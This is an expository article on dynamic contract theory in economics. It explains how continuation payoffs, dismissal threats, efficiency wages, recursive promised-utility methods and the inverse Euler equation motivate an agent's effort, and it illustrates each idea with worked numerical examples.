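# Dynamic contracts: continuation payoffs as rewards and punishments

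## How can a future payoff motivate effort today?

The theory of dynamic contracts is a branch of economics that studies how one party can motivate another over many periods. The principal, such as an employer, client or government, wants work done. The agent does the work and bears the burden of effort. The principal sees the results, which depend on both effort and luck, but not the effort itself. This problem is called moral hazard. For example, if a sales representative closes no deals in March, the employer can't tell whether the representative stayed at home or had a bad month.

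A contract for a single task can address this difficulty only by tying pay to the result. In a continuing relationship, today's result can also affect whether the agent keeps his job, wins promotion or earns more next year. These consequences change his continuation payoff, which is the expected discounted value to him, from a given moment on, of future pay net of the cost of future effort. Firms use both methods at once. *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Sannikov, 2007) lists piecework and bonuses as short-term incentives, and promotions and permanent raises as long-term ones.

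"Discounted" means that a later payoff counts for less than an immediate one. The discount factor δ measures how much less. With δ = 0.9, a payment of 10 next period is worth 9 today. Since δ = 1/(1 + r), this corresponds to an interest rate r of one ninth, or about 11 percent a period.

### What a one-off contract costs

Suppose an agent has a single task and can either work, at a cost of 1, or shirk, at no cost. The task succeeds with probability 0.9 if he works and 0.6 if he shirks. His outside payoff, which he gets if he turns the principal down, is zero. He is risk-neutral, so he cares about his expected pay and not about how much it varies.

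If the principal could observe the agent's effort, she would pay him 1, the cost of that effort. Because she cannot, she has to pay him more after a success than after a failure. Effort raises the chance of success by 0.3, so it raises his expected pay by 0.3 for each unit of that gap. To cover his cost of 1, the gap must therefore be at least 1/0.3, or about 3.33.

How much this costs her depends on whether she can take money from the agent as well as give it. If she can, she could pay him 1.33 after a success and fine him 2.00 after a failure. The gap is 3.33, so he works, and his expected pay is 0.9 × 1.33 − 0.1 × 2.00 = 1.00. This just covers the cost of his effort, so she pays no more than she would if she could observe it. But most employees cannot or need not pay such fines. Under limited liability, where payments cannot fall below a floor (here zero), her best option is to pay 3.33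 after a success and nothing after a failure. Expected pay is now 0.9 × 3.33 = 3.00, which leaves the agent a surplus of 2.00 after the cost of his effort, called a rent.

A rent only transfers money between the parties, but it can lead the principal to forgo worthwhile effort. Suppose a success is worth S more to her than a failure. Effort then creates an expected gain of 0.3 × S at a cost of 1, so the two parties together gain from it whenever S exceeds 3.33. Because the principal must pay an expected bonus of 3.00 to induce effort, she does so only when S exceeds 10. When S is between 3.33 and 10, she lets the agent shirk.

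When the agent is risk-averse, the one-off contract is inefficient even if the principal can fine him. Suppose his utility is the square root of his pay, effort lowers it by one unit, and he could have a utility of 4 elsewhere. If the principal can see his effort, a flat payment of 25 is enough, since √25 − 1 = 4. If she cannot, she needs a gap of 3.33 in utility between success and failure, and the cheapest way to create it is to pay 28.44 after a success and 4 after a failure, for an average of 26.00. The extra 1.00 only compensates the agent for bearing risk, and neither side is better off for it.

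### The basic inequality

Now let the relationship go on after the result is in. Write u₊ and u₋ for the agent's utility from today's pay after a success and after a failure, and W₊ and W₋ for his continuation payoff from the next period onwards in each case. A success brings him u₊ + δW₊ in all, a failure u₋ + δW₋. Effort moves 0.3 of probability from the second total to the first, so he works if

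0.3 × [(u₊ + δW₊) − (u₋ + δW₋)] ≥ 1.

This is the agent's incentive constraint, the condition that he does at least as well by making the intended effort as by any other choice. Hoffmann and Pfeil's lecture slides, *Dynamic Principal Agent Models* (2012), give the general form: the gap between the two totals must be at least the cost of effort divided by the effect of effort on the chance of success. In the example the required gap is 3.33, as in the one-off contract, but the principal now has two ways to fill it. She can raise the agent's expected future pay after a good result, which Hoffmann and Pfeil call a "carrot", or lower it after a bad one, which they call a "stick". The two count equally toward the gap.

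Only the gap between W₊ and W₋ motivates effort, so a wage that is certain to rise gives no incentive. Suppose the principal promises a raise of 5 a period, starting next period and lasting forever, whatever the results. The agent values this promise at 45 today, far more than his effort cost of 1, but it adds the same amount to W₊ and W₋ and leaves the gap unchanged. The promise makes the job more attractive, which loosens his participation constraint, the condition that he does at least as well inside the relationship as outside it. Once he has the job, though, he has no more reason to work than before, because a bad result doesn't put the raise at risk.

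### Dismissal after a failure

The simplest way to put it at risk is to end the job. Suppose the principal pays a flat wage w each period regardless of the result, keeps the agent after a success and dismisses him after a failure. Today's pay is then the same in both cases, so the whole incentive has to come from the future. After a failure the agent gets his outside payoff, zero. After a success he still has the job, and V stands for what holding the job is worth to him at the start of a period. The inequality becomes

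0.3 × 0.9 × V ≥ 1, so V must be at least 1/0.27, or about 3.70.

The wage w must be high enough to make the job worth V = 3.70 to the agent. A working agent receives w, bears a cost of 1, and keeps the job with probability 0.9, in which case it is again worth V one period later. With a discount factor of 0.9, V = w − 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, which gives w = 1 + 0.19 × V, or about 1.70.

That compares with 3.00 under the bonus, for the same effort from the same agent. The principal saves money because the value of the job can motivate the agent in every period he keeps it, whereas a bonus motivates only one period's work and she must offer another the next period. She pays him 0.70 a period, but he risks losing the job's full value of 3.70 each time.

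The method depends on the agent's caring about the future. The wage formula can also be written as w = 1 + (r + 0.1)/0.3, which rises with the interest rate at which he discounts. At a discount factor of two thirds the required wage reaches 3.00, and dismissal with a flat wage no longer has any advantage over the bonus. At one half the required wage is 4.67. Even for a patient agent, a flat wage is not the cheapest arrangement. If the principal pays only after successes, and still dismisses after a failure, then 1.53 per success is enough, or 1.38 on average. The job is now worth only 2.00 to him, but the payment and the discounted value of keeping the job still add up to the required difference between success and failure, 1.53 + 0.9 × 2.00 = 3.33.

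The saving has a price. An agent who works still fails one time in ten, and each failure costs him his job. Under this contract he always works, and a principal who has done the sums knows it, so she knows every time that she is dismissing someone who did nothing wrong. She cannot spare him without undoing the incentive: if he expected forgiveness, W₋ would rise to 3.70, the gap would close and he would shirk. One worker in ten therefore leaves each period although nobody has shirked, and the average job lasts ten periods. If she can hire an equally good replacement the next morning, the loss falls on the agent alone. If she cannot, both of them lose whatever the relationship would still have produced. (Whether she will actually carry out the threat when the time comes is a separate problem.)

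### Bonds, seniority and unemployment

The threat of dismissal motivates an agent only if his job is worth more to him than the alternative. The early literature is largely about where that extra value comes from and who pays for it.

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, studied officials whom offenders might bribe. They proposed paying officials enough that the expected loss from being caught and dismissed would exceed the value of a bribe, and recovering the expense through an entrance fee. The fee is a bond that the employee forfeits if dismissed, so it has the same role as the fine in the one-off contract. In the running example, the principal would charge 3.70 for a job worth 3.70. The agent is then no better off taking the job than staying outside, but once he has paid the fee, he has as much to lose as he would without it. The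 principal's expected wage bill over the life of the job, discounted to the start, is 8.96. Subtracting the fee leaves 5.26, which is exactly the cost of the agent's effort over the same period.

Lang (1987), in *Why Was There Mandatory Retirement?*, gives the algebra for a workplace where only shirkers lose their jobs. The bond is (1 + r) times the cost of effort, divided by the chance of catching a shirker. With the example's numbers, this is again 3.70. The employer pays interest on the bond as part of each wage and returns the principal at retirement. The wage would then be 1.37, with 1.00 for effort and 0.37 in interest. The remaining 0.33 of the example's 1.70 wage compensates an honest worker for the risk of losing his bond through bad luck.

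Johnsen and Marcus (2020), in *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct*, apply the same kind of reasoning to police officers, who have a pension to lose. Employers rarely ask workers to post an explicit bond, though. Akerlof and Katz (1986), in *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?*, note that when the airline TWA charged trainee flight attendants between $250 and $1,000 for a course, it was unusual enough to make the newspapers. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, give two reasons why bonds are rare: workers may not have the money, and an employer who holds a bond gains by falsely accusing a worker of shirking.

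Edward Lazear's 1979 paper on mandatory retirement showed how an employee can post a bond without handing over any cash. The employee is paid less than the value of what he produces when he is young and more when he is old. Lazear (1990), in *Adjusting to an Aging Labor Force*, later described such workers as in effect holding their firm's bonds. This arrangement also explains compulsory retirement ages. An older employee who earns more than he produces will want to stay even after his work is worth less than his leisure, so the parties have to fix the leaving date in advance.

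Suppose the agent in the example earns nothing in his first period and 1.70 in every later one. He works from the first day, because next period's job is worth 3.70 and he would lose the chance of it if he failed. But the job is now worth only 2.00 to him when he starts, since −1 + 0.81 × 3.70 = 2.00. A steeper profile, with nothing for two periods and 2.10 a period after that, gives him the same 2.00. Many profiles are equally good for both sides if both discount the future at the same rate. Lang criticizes the theory for this, because it predicts a particular path of wages only if bonds are costly for some reason, such as workers being more impatient than firms. Unlike the certain raise in the earlier example, these pay rises motivate the agent because he loses them if he is dismissed.

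Shapiro and Stiglitz set bonds aside altogether and supposed that firms pay a flat wage. Their condition for a worker not to shirk is

w ≥ rVᵤ + (r + b + q)e/q,

where e is the cost of effort, q the rate at which the firm catches a shirker, b the rate at which workers leave for unrelated reasons, and Vᵤ the value of being unemployed. Putting in e = 1, q = 0.3, b = 0.1, r = 1/9 and Vᵤ = 0 gives 1.70, the wage in the running example. The match is exact, although the stories differ. In their model the firm dismisses only those it has caught shirking, and b covers events such as a worker's moving away, so the threat hangs over everyone and in equilibrium falls on nobody. In the running example the principal sees only results, and 0.1 is the chance that an honest worker fails. A worker deciding whether to make an effort need not care why he might lose the job anyway, so the arithmetic comes out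 the same.

Their larger contribution was to ask where Vᵤ comes from. If a dismissed worker could walk into an equally good job the next day, dismissal would cost him nothing and he would shirk at any wage. Each firm therefore tries to pay more than the others. Once all of them have done so, nobody's job is special, but labour has become dearer, firms hire fewer people, and the wait for a new job becomes the punishment. With no unemployment benefit, the required wage is

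w ≥ e + (e/q)(b/u + r),

where u is the unemployment rate. In the example's numbers it is 3.04 when a fifth of the workforce is unemployed, 4.70 at a tenth and 8.04 at a twentieth, and it grows without limit as u approaches zero. Full employment and honest effort cannot coexist in this model. Nor can the unemployed get work by offering to accept less, because an employer knows that at a lower wage they would shirk. This above-market pay is what economists call an efficiency wage.

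The outcome is also inefficient in general. A firm counts the full wage as the cost of another worker, while society gives up only the worker's effort, so in the basic model firms hire too few people. Shapiro and Stiglitz propose a wage subsidy funded by a tax on profits. They also find that unemployment benefits raise unemployment, because benefits make losing a job a weaker punishment and firms must pay higher wages to restore it. This happens even if people search for work just as hard.

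Critics replied that a bond would make the unemployment unnecessary. A firm with a queue of applicants could charge for the job, or hide the charge in a low starting wage, until the queue disappeared. Akerlof and Katz answered the point about low starting wages. They treat the pay that a firm withholds from a worker as a trust fund, which he loses if the firm catches him shirking. He stops shirking only when the fund exceeds his gain from shirking divided by the chance of getting caught, and the fund is empty on his first day. Similarly, in the running example, a first wage of zero still leaves the agent 2.00 better off than he would be outside the job. Removing that gain would take a first wage of minus 2.00, which is an upfront bond.

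A firm that cannot charge for jobs must therefore either put a premium into the fund at the start, and so pay more than the market requires, or accept shirking by its newest recruits. In Akerlof and Katz's basic model, where a worker's productivity and outside wage stay constant, the premium is always cheaper. Accepting shirking can be cheaper when productivity rises steeply with experience, because new recruits produce little and the firm loses little if they shirk. But the premium is again cheaper if recruits gain experience only by working. Firms also have cheaper options, such as starting new employees in jobs that are easy to monitor and moving them to positions of trust once they have enough to lose.

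## Why can one number stand in for the agent's whole record?

In the contracts described so far, the principal reacts only to the latest result or to the agent's length of service. She could use much more of his record, for example by forgiving a failure that follows ten successes or paying a bonus for three successes in a row. If every period ends in success or failure, ten periods can produce 1,024 different records, and twenty can produce more than a million. A twenty-period contract that sets a payment after each period for every possible record so far contains 2,097,150 payments, and an open-ended contract contains infinitely many. The principal also cannot choose these payments one at a time, because a payment in period twenty affects the agent's effort in period one.

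Spear and Srivastava (1987) showed in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting* that the principal can run the best contract by keeping track of a single number, the agent's promised utility W. This is the continuation payoff she owes him at the start of a period. A good result raises W and a bad one lowers it, and she needs only its current value to decide what to do next.

### Swapping one future for another

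The future affects the agent's incentive constraint only through two numbers, W₊ and W₋, his continuation payoffs after a success and after a failure. If the principal rewrites everything that follows a success but keeps the new terms worth W₊ to the agent, his reasons to work today don't change. Neither do his reasons to work in any earlier period, since those depended on the later terms only through their value to him.

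The principal can use this freedom to raise her profit. Suppose a success earns her 4 and a failure loses her 6, so that work brings in an average of 3 a period and shirking an average of 0. Under the contract with a flat wage of 1.70 and dismissal after a failure, the job is worth 3.70 to an agent who has just succeeded in his first period, and the principal expects a discounted profit of 6.82 from the rest of the relationship. If he fails in his second period, he collects his 1.70 and leaves.

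The principal could instead pay him nothing after that failure and hold a lottery to decide whether he stays. With a probability of 94.6 percent, he keeps his job on the terms that were worth 2.00 to him (1.53 for each success and dismissal at the next failure). Otherwise he leaves. The lottery is worth 0.9 × 0.946 × 2.00 = 1.70 to him, the same as the wage it replaces, so he works as before in both periods. But the principal's expected profit rises to 7.72, because she now usually keeps him after a failure and continues to earn from his work.

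The original contract was therefore not the best one, and the same reasoning applies after every possible record. Whatever the agent has done, the rest of an optimal contract must be the most profitable one that gives him the same utility. Otherwise, the principal could replace it with a better one without affecting anything that came before. So the principal can treat two agents with the same W identically from then on, even if their records are very different.

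If no single shirk benefits the agent, no plan of several shirks does either. When he reaches the last shirk in the plan, that period's incentive constraint makes working at least as good, so he loses nothing by dropping it. He can then drop the one before it for the same reason, and so on until none remain. A plan with infinitely many shirks can't benefit him either, because he discounts later payoffs, so it is worth almost the same as a plan that stops after a very long time. Golosov, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2016), in *Recursive Contracts and Endogenously Incomplete Markets*, use the same reduction in a related problem, where a government insures people against shocks that only they observe.

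The argument requires the principal to know what a given set of future terms is worth to the agent. In the running example she does, because past effort doesn't affect later chances of success, so a worker and a shirker with the same record face the same prospects. If effort has lasting effects, or the agent has secret savings, two agents with the same record may value the same terms differently, so W alone is not enough. *Contracting over persistent information* (2020), for example, adds the agent's beliefs as a second variable.

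### The problem the principal solves each period

Let F(W) be the highest profit the principal can expect when she owes the agent W. At the start of a period she decides whether to ask for effort. She also chooses the agent's utility from today's pay after each result, u₊ and u₋, and his next promised utility, W₊ and W₋. Write c(u) for the pay that gives him utility u. This is u itself if he is risk-neutral, and u² if his utility is the square root of his pay. Write y₊ and y₋ for what a success and a failure earn her. If she asks for effort, then

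F(W) = max { 0.9 × [y₊ − c(u₊) + δF(W₊)] + 0.1 × [y₋ − c(u₋) + δF(W₋)] },

and her choices must satisfy two conditions:

0.9 × (u₊ + δW₊) + 0.1 × (u₋ + δW₋) − 1 = W,

0.3 × [(u₊ + δW₊) − (u₋ + δW₋)] ≥ 1.

If the principal lets the agent shirk, the probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4, and the cost of 1 disappears from the first condition. The second condition reverses, so the gap between the totals can be at most 3.33. She picks whichever option earns her more at the current W, so the effort she asks for can change as W changes.

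Economists call the equation for F a Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The unknown function F appears on both sides because the value of the relationship today includes its value tomorrow. The principal can now solve a one-period problem for each value of W instead of choosing an infinite list of payments.

The first of the two conditions, the promise-keeping constraint, holds with equality, so the principal may not give the agent more than she owes him, even if she would like to. Koeppl's *Dynamic Contracts* (2014) explains that extra generosity now can break an incentive constraint from an earlier period, much as forgiving a failure would undo the threat of dismissal. Koeppl also treats a case where giving "at least W" is enough, in which a household with a fluctuating but visible income can leave its insurer at any time. The insurer only has to keep the household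 from leaving, and a more generous future never makes leaving more attractive.

At the start of the relationship the principal has not yet promised the agent anything, so she picks the W that earns her the most among those he would accept. If she can fine him, she starts him at his outside payoff. Under limited liability she may have to start him higher, as with the job worth 2.00 to an agent whose outside payoff was zero.

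Spear and Srivastava's own model allows any number of output levels and a continuous range of effort. Lambert's slides *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting* set out the solution as four functions. Effort and profit depend on the promised payoff W, while pay and the next promise depend on both W and output. Golosov and colleagues describe later applications of the method to social insurance, lending to entrepreneurs and borrowing between countries. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) covers Sannikov's continuous-time version, which uses the same single variable.

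### One step of the running example

When the principal asks for effort and gives no more incentive than she needs, the two conditions hold with equality and determine the sum of the agent's utility today and the discounted promise. This sum must be W + 1.33 after a success and W − 2 after a failure. The difference is the required 3.33, and the average, 0.9 × (W + 1.33) + 0.1 × (W − 2) = W + 1, is the debt plus the cost of effort.

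The conditions don't determine how the principal divides each total between today and the future. Suppose she owes a risk-neutral agent 3.70 and must deliver 5.04 after a success and 1.70 after a failure. She can split each of those two amounts between today and the future in many ways.

| Arrangement | Pay and next promise after a success | Pay and next promise after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Flat wage, dismissal after a failure | 1.70 and 3.70 | 1.70 and 0 |
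| Pay everything now, then part | 5.04 and 0 | 1.70 and 0 |
| Pay nothing now | 0 and 5.60 | 0 and 1.89 |
| Bonus and fine, same job either way | 1.70 and 3.70 | −1.63 and 3.70 |

The agent values all four rows equally and works equally hard in each, but the rows aren't worth the same to the principal. If a success earns her 4 and a failure loses her 6, she expects 6.82 from offering the flat wage with dismissal for as long as he stays. Paying everything at once and parting loses her 1.70. Repeating the bonus and fine every period brings her 16.30, because she never dismisses him and so never gives up the surplus of 2 that his work creates each period. If she can't collect a fine, she has to choose among the other three rows.

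### Paying now or promising more

A small change to any of these arrangements shows what the best division looks like. Suppose the principal lowers the agent's utility from today's pay after a success by a small amount ε and raises his next promise by ε/δ. His total, u₊ + δW₊, stays the same, so both conditions still hold. She saves c′(u₊) × ε today, where c′(u) is the cost of giving him one more unit of utility through pay. Next period she bears an extra cost of −F′(W₊) × ε/δ, which is worth −F′(W₊) × ε today. If one of these is larger, she can gain by shifting utility towards the cheaper date. At the optimum, therefore,

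c′(u₊) = −F′(W₊),

and the same holds after a failure. The cost of rewarding the agent now equals the cost of promising him more later. (Where pay is already at its floor of zero she can't cut it any further, and c′ may exceed −F′.)

If an agent's utility is the square root of his pay, the marginal cost of giving him utility u today, c′(u), is 2u. Suppose the principal plans to give him a utility of 6 today, which means pay of 36, and an extra unit of promised utility would cost her 10. Cutting today's utility to 5.9 lowers his pay to 34.81 and saves her 1.19. To compensate him, she must give him 0.11 more units of utility next period, which costs 1.00 in today's terms. She should keep shifting utility to the future until the marginal costs of current and promised utility are equal. If the agent is risk-neutral, fines are allowed and there are no dismissals, both marginal costs are always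 1, so any division between today and the future is equally good.

The same prices explain how far each result should move the agent's reward. At the optimum,

c′(u) = λ + μ × (1 − likelihood ratio).

The likelihood ratio of a result is how many times more probable it is when the agent shirks than when he works. It is 0.4/0.1 = 4 for a failure and 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67 for a success. λ = −F′(W) is the cost of owing the agent one more unit, and μ is the cost of tightening the incentive constraint.

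The one-off contract for the risk-averse agent, which paid 28.44 after a success and 4 after a failure, fits the formula with λ = 10 and μ = 2. After a success, c′ is 2 × √28.44 = 10.67, which equals 10 + 2 × 0.33. After a failure, it is 2 × √4 = 4, which equals 10 − 2 × 3. The punishment for a failure is much larger than the reward for a success because a failure is much stronger evidence of shirking.

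In a continuing relationship, −F′ of the next promise must also equal this expression, so a good result raises both pay and the promise. Spear and Srivastava found that for every W there is an output level at which the promise stays the same. A small change in effort wouldn't change the probability of that output, so the term in μ is zero and the next promise has the same marginal cost to the principal as the current one.

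The condition also means that, when F is strictly concave and pay is above its floor, today's pay determines the next promise. A new manager who knew F could work out what the firm owes an employee from the last payslip alone. Koeppl also solves his insurance problem using a different running number, the sum of the prices (Lagrange multipliers) on the household's past participation constraints plus the price of the initial promise. That sum equals −F′(W), so it carries the same information as W.

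### Which promises can the principal keep?

The Bellman equation assumes that the principal can deliver the promises W₊ and W₋, but she can't keep every promise. Suppose pay must lie between 0 and 5 a period, the agent must work in every period, and she can't dismiss him. Then she can promise him W only if she can deliver W − 2 after a failure and W + 1.33 after a success, using today's pay and another promise she can keep, so whether one promise is feasible depends on which others are.

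Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, showed how to deal with this circularity. A bounded set of promises is self-generating if the principal could deliver each of them today, assuming she can draw next period's promises from the same set. She can keep every promise in such a set, because she delivers today's promise with pay and a new promise from the set, delivers that one in the same way, and so on without end.

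The same idea can be used to compute the feasible promises. The computation starts with a range that is certainly wide enough, here 0 to 50, since 50 is the value of receiving 5 every period forever without working. If next period's promises can lie anywhere in this range, the totals she can deliver also run from 0 to 50. Both W − 2 and W + 1.33 must lie in that range, so W must be between 2 and 48.67. Repeating the step with this narrower range gives 3.80 and 47.47, and further steps shrink it toward 20 to 36.67. The lower end is what the agent gets if the principal pays the one-off bonus of 3.33 for every success forever, which leaves him a rent of 2 a period.

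If the principal can dismiss the agent, she can also promise him zero. The feasible promises are then zero and anything from 2 to 36.67, so being able to dismiss him lowers the smallest promise she can make to a working agent from 20 to 2.

The set of promises has to be bounded, because otherwise the principal could keep each promise by making a larger one. She could honour a debt of 10 by promising 11.11 next period, honour that by promising 12.35, and so on, satisfying the promise-keeping constraint at every step without ever paying the agent. A bound rules this out because the debt would eventually exceed it.

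Pearce and colleagues developed the method for repeated games, in which several players see only noisy signals of each other's actions and nobody can commit. Each element of their sets is therefore a list of payoffs, one per player. Self-generation first appeared in the same three economists' 1986 work on cartels, according to a passage from Pearce in *Bang-bang rewards* (2005). The three also proved that, if payoffs are expressed as averages per period, the set of equilibrium values can only grow as the players become more patient.

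Their best-known result is the "bang-bang" property: equilibrium play can use only the extreme points of the value set as continuations, meaning points that don't lie between two others in the set. Where F is strictly concave, every point on its graph is extreme, so the principal can still promise any W there, but the result rules out continuations that earn her less than F(W). In the example with output of 4 and −6, F is a straight line between 0 and 2, so a promise of 1.89 is not extreme. The principal delivers it with a lottery between 0 and 2, as she did when she gave the agent a 94.6 percent chance of keeping his job.

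### Computing the contract by linear programming

With more realistic utility functions and many levels of effort, nobody can solve the Bellman equation by hand. The incentive constraint also makes the equation hard to solve by computer, since an algorithm that improves a contract step by step can get stuck at one that is better than similar contracts but not the best. Phelan and Townsend's *Computing Multi-Period, Information-Constrained Optima* (1991) avoids this problem by letting the principal choose probabilities.

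They restricted effort, output, pay and the next promise to finite grids. For each current W, the principal chooses a number Π(a, q, c, W′) for every combination, which is the probability that she recommends effort a, output is q, she pays c and she promises W′. Expected profit is a sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed number, q − c + δF(W′). The constraints are sums of the same kind:

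- The probabilities are not negative and add up to one.
- The agent's expected utility, including the discounted promise, equals W.
- Output follows its true odds. In the running example, nine tenths of the probability attached to "work" must fall on success, because the principal controls pay and promises but not luck.
- The agent does at least as well by following each recommendation as by ignoring it.

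The last constraint is also linear, because an agent who shirks when told to work changes only the probabilities of the results. His payoff from shirking is the same sum with each success weighted by 0.67 and each failure by 4, the likelihood ratios. The whole problem is then a linear program, so a solution that can't be improved locally is the best overall.

To find F, the computer starts from a guess, solves one optimization problem for each W on the grid, uses the resulting profits as the next guess, and repeats. With a discount factor of 0.9, the largest possible error shrinks by at least a tenth each round, so 44 rounds reduce it to under 1 percent of its initial size.

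The lotteries are partly a mathematical convenience. If the agent's utility from pay is separate from his cost of effort, random pay only adds risk for which the principal must compensate him. The program then randomizes pay, if at all, only between neighbouring grid points, which is a sign that the grid is coarse. Lotteries over promises can be valuable in themselves, as with the promise of 1.89. Randomization can also guarantee that a best contract exists. *Randomisation with moral hazard* (Kršek and Possamaï, 2023) proves this in continuous time by letting the agent randomize his actions.

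The main drawback is the number of probabilities. Two levels of effort, two levels of output, 50 levels of pay and 50 promises give 10,000 probabilities for each W. With 100 levels of effort and 50 of output, and the same pay and promises, there would be 12.5 million.

### When is it enough to rule out small deviations?

If the agent can only work or shirk, the principal has one deviation to prevent. Spear and Srivastava let him choose from a continuous range of effort, so she has to make sure that he prefers the intended level to every other. They used a common shortcut, the first-order approach, which requires only that he can't gain by working slightly more or less. Lambert lists its validity among the model's assumptions. The shortcut fails if the agent would lose by easing off a little but gain by giving up altogether. The contract it produces then looks optimal, but the agent doesn't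 choose the effort the principal intended.

James Mirrlees showed in a paper that circulated from 1975 that the approach isn't valid in general. William Rogerson in 1985 and Ian Jewitt in 1988 found restrictive conditions under which it is valid. Rogerson's conditions exclude normally distributed output, and Jewitt's theorem doesn't allow for a floor on pay.

Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, explain this history and argue that people are usually pessimistic about the approach because they require it to work for every possible outside option. They prove that, in a single period with limited liability, the approach is valid once the agent's outside option is good enough, provided that he is sufficiently risk-averse and output behaves regularly at the low end.

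In the leading example, output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $50,000, and the agent has log utility and $50,000 of his own. If his outside option is worth minus $1,000, the cheapest contract the principal can offer pays nothing unless output is quite high. This tempts him to make no effort and live on his savings, so the first-order approach gives the wrong answer. The approach gives the right answer for all the positive outside wages shown, because a better outside option forces the principal to start paying at lower levels of output, and a little effort then benefits even an agent who is far from the target.

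Azevedo and Wolff also tried 25 numerical specifications. Except in those with a fat-tailed distribution (Student's t), which they included as a hard case, the approach worked at every outside wage above a threshold. That threshold was at most slightly higher than the wage a principal would choose if the agent had no alternative.

Chade and Swinkels (2025), in *Initiative*, study an agent who chooses between safe and risky projects as well as how hard to work. According to Azevedo and Wolff, a later version shows that if the contract for square-root utility makes the agent choose the intended action, then so do the contracts for a broader class of utility functions once his outside option is good enough.

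In the Bellman equation, W acts as the outside option because the period's contract must deliver that much utility. So the first-order approach is probably safest for agents with good records and least reliable for those whose failures have brought W close to its minimum. This is an inference, because Azevedo and Wolff's theorem covers only one period. In a dynamic contract, the principal rewards the agent with both pay and promises, so the cost of a reward depends on F as well as on the agent's utility function. Extending the theorem would require showing that this combined cost satisfies the same conditions.

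A more practical option is to solve the problem with the shortcut and then check the answer. Azevedo and Wolff's algorithm finds the cheapest contract that rules out small deviations, searches for the agent's most profitable large deviation, adds a constraint against it, and repeats until no large deviation is profitable. It takes between 93 and 356 milliseconds on problems similar to ones that took 51 minutes in a 2004 linear-programming study, though part of the difference is faster hardware. Speed matters more in a long contract than in a one-off one, because the principal must solve a problem like this for each value of W in each round. With 100 values and 44 rounds, the 4,400 problems would take 156 days at 51 minutes each and about 22 minutes at 0.3 seconds each.

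## Why spread a reward over time, and where does that lead?

A principal who owes the agent a reward can pay it now or promise it for later, and in the best contract an extra unit of utility costs her the same either way. If the agent is risk-averse, the principal therefore pays a little of the reward at once and the rest over a very long time. In many models, applying this rule period after period eventually makes almost every agent poor.

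### A small raise that lasts

The agent's utility is again the square root of his pay, less one unit when he works, and he could have a utility of 4 a period elsewhere. If the principal needs his effort only in the first period but employs him for many periods after that, his lifetime utility must still be 3.33 higher after a success than after a failure.

If she creates the whole gap in the first period, the risk costs her 1.00, as in the one-off contract. Pay here is the square of utility, so his average pay exceeds the square of his average utility by the variance of his utility, 0.9 × 0.1 × 3.33² ≈ 1.00. This variance grows with the square of the gap, so half the gap costs a quarter as much.

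So she does better to divide the reward. Over two periods without discounting, a gap of 1.67 in each period costs her 0.25 per period, or 0.50 in total. Over T periods, the gap in each is 3.33/T, which costs her 1/T² per period, or 1/T in total.

Discounting limits the saving because later periods count for less. At δ = 0.9, an extra unit of utility every period forever is worth 10 units today, so a permanent utility gap of 0.33 is enough. The principal pays 17.08 every period if the agent succeeded and 14.44 if he failed.

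| How long the reward lasts | Gap in utility each period | Cost of risk each period | Total cost of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One period | 3.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two periods, no discounting | 1.67 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Ten periods, no discounting | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Forever, δ = 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

She also saves on the compensation for the effort itself, which costs her 9.00 if she pays it at once and 8.10 if she permanently raises his pay by a small amount.

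When the principal needs effort in every period, she makes a small permanent change to the agent's pay after each result. Suppose the agent starts with a utility of 5 a period from his pay, which covers his effort and matches what he could have elsewhere. Each success then raises this utility by 0.033, and each failure lowers it by 0.30. He earns 25.33 after a first success and 22.09 after a first failure, and he needs nine successes to make up for one failure. Each period's incentive costs the principal 0.10 in risk, a tenth of what a one-off bonus would cost.

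### Why today's result must affect tomorrow's pay

The example depends on a convenient utility function, but in 1985 William Rogerson proved two results that hold for any risk-averse agent whose utility from pay is separate from his cost of effort. These results appear in a different paper from his work on the first-order approach. *Notes on Inverse Euler equation and Savings Distortions*, from a 2012 MIT course in public economics, derive the central equation by moving a little utility from one date to another.

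In the best contract, as before, the principal can't gain by moving a small amount of utility ε between today's pay and the next promise. Suppose she cuts the agent's utility from today's pay by ε and keeps the larger promise by raising his utility from next period's pay by ε/δ, whether he succeeds or fails. His reasons to work stay the same in both periods. The move saves her c′(u) × ε today, where c′(u) is the cost of one more unit of utility, and the present value of the extra pay is ε times the average of next period's c′(u). Today's c′(u) must therefore equal the average of next period's.

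The cost of a unit of utility is the reciprocal of the agent's marginal utility of consumption. If one more unit of pay gives him 0.1 units of utility, a unit of utility costs 10. The condition is therefore

1/u′(c today) = E[1/u′(c next period)],

where u′(c) is the marginal utility of consuming c and E means the average over next period's possible results. Economists call this the inverse Euler equation. The ordinary Euler equation, u′(c today) = E[u′(c next period)], describes someone who can save and borrow freely at an interest rate that matches his discount factor.

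Rogerson also showed that the best contract has memory, meaning that the agent's pay next period depends on how he did today. The lecture notes *Dynamic Moral Hazard* prove this by contradiction. If next period's pay didn't depend on today's result, the right-hand side of the equation would be the same after a success and after a failure. The left-hand side would then be the same too, so today's pay wouldn't depend on the result either, and the agent would have no reason to work.

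A principal who repeats the one-off contract therefore wastes money. After a failure she pays 4, which gives the agent a utility of 2, and next period she will give him an average utility of 5. She could instead give him 0.1 more utility today, which costs her 0.41, and 0.111 less next period whatever the result, which saves her 0.99 in today's money. He would work as hard as before in both periods, and she would be 0.58 better off.

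### Does pay rise over time?

A principal who defers rewards need not offer a rising wage, because the inverse Euler equation fixes the average of 1/u′(c) but not the average of the wage c.

Suppose next period's pay will be 20 or 30 with equal probability. If the agent's utility is the square root of his pay, the equation requires pay of 24.75 today, so his pay rises on average. If his utility is logarithmic, it requires exactly 25, so his pay stays the same on average. If he is more risk-averse, with a utility of −1/c where c is his pay, it requires 25.50, so his pay falls on average. In the running example, with square-root utility, average pay rises by 0.01 a period.

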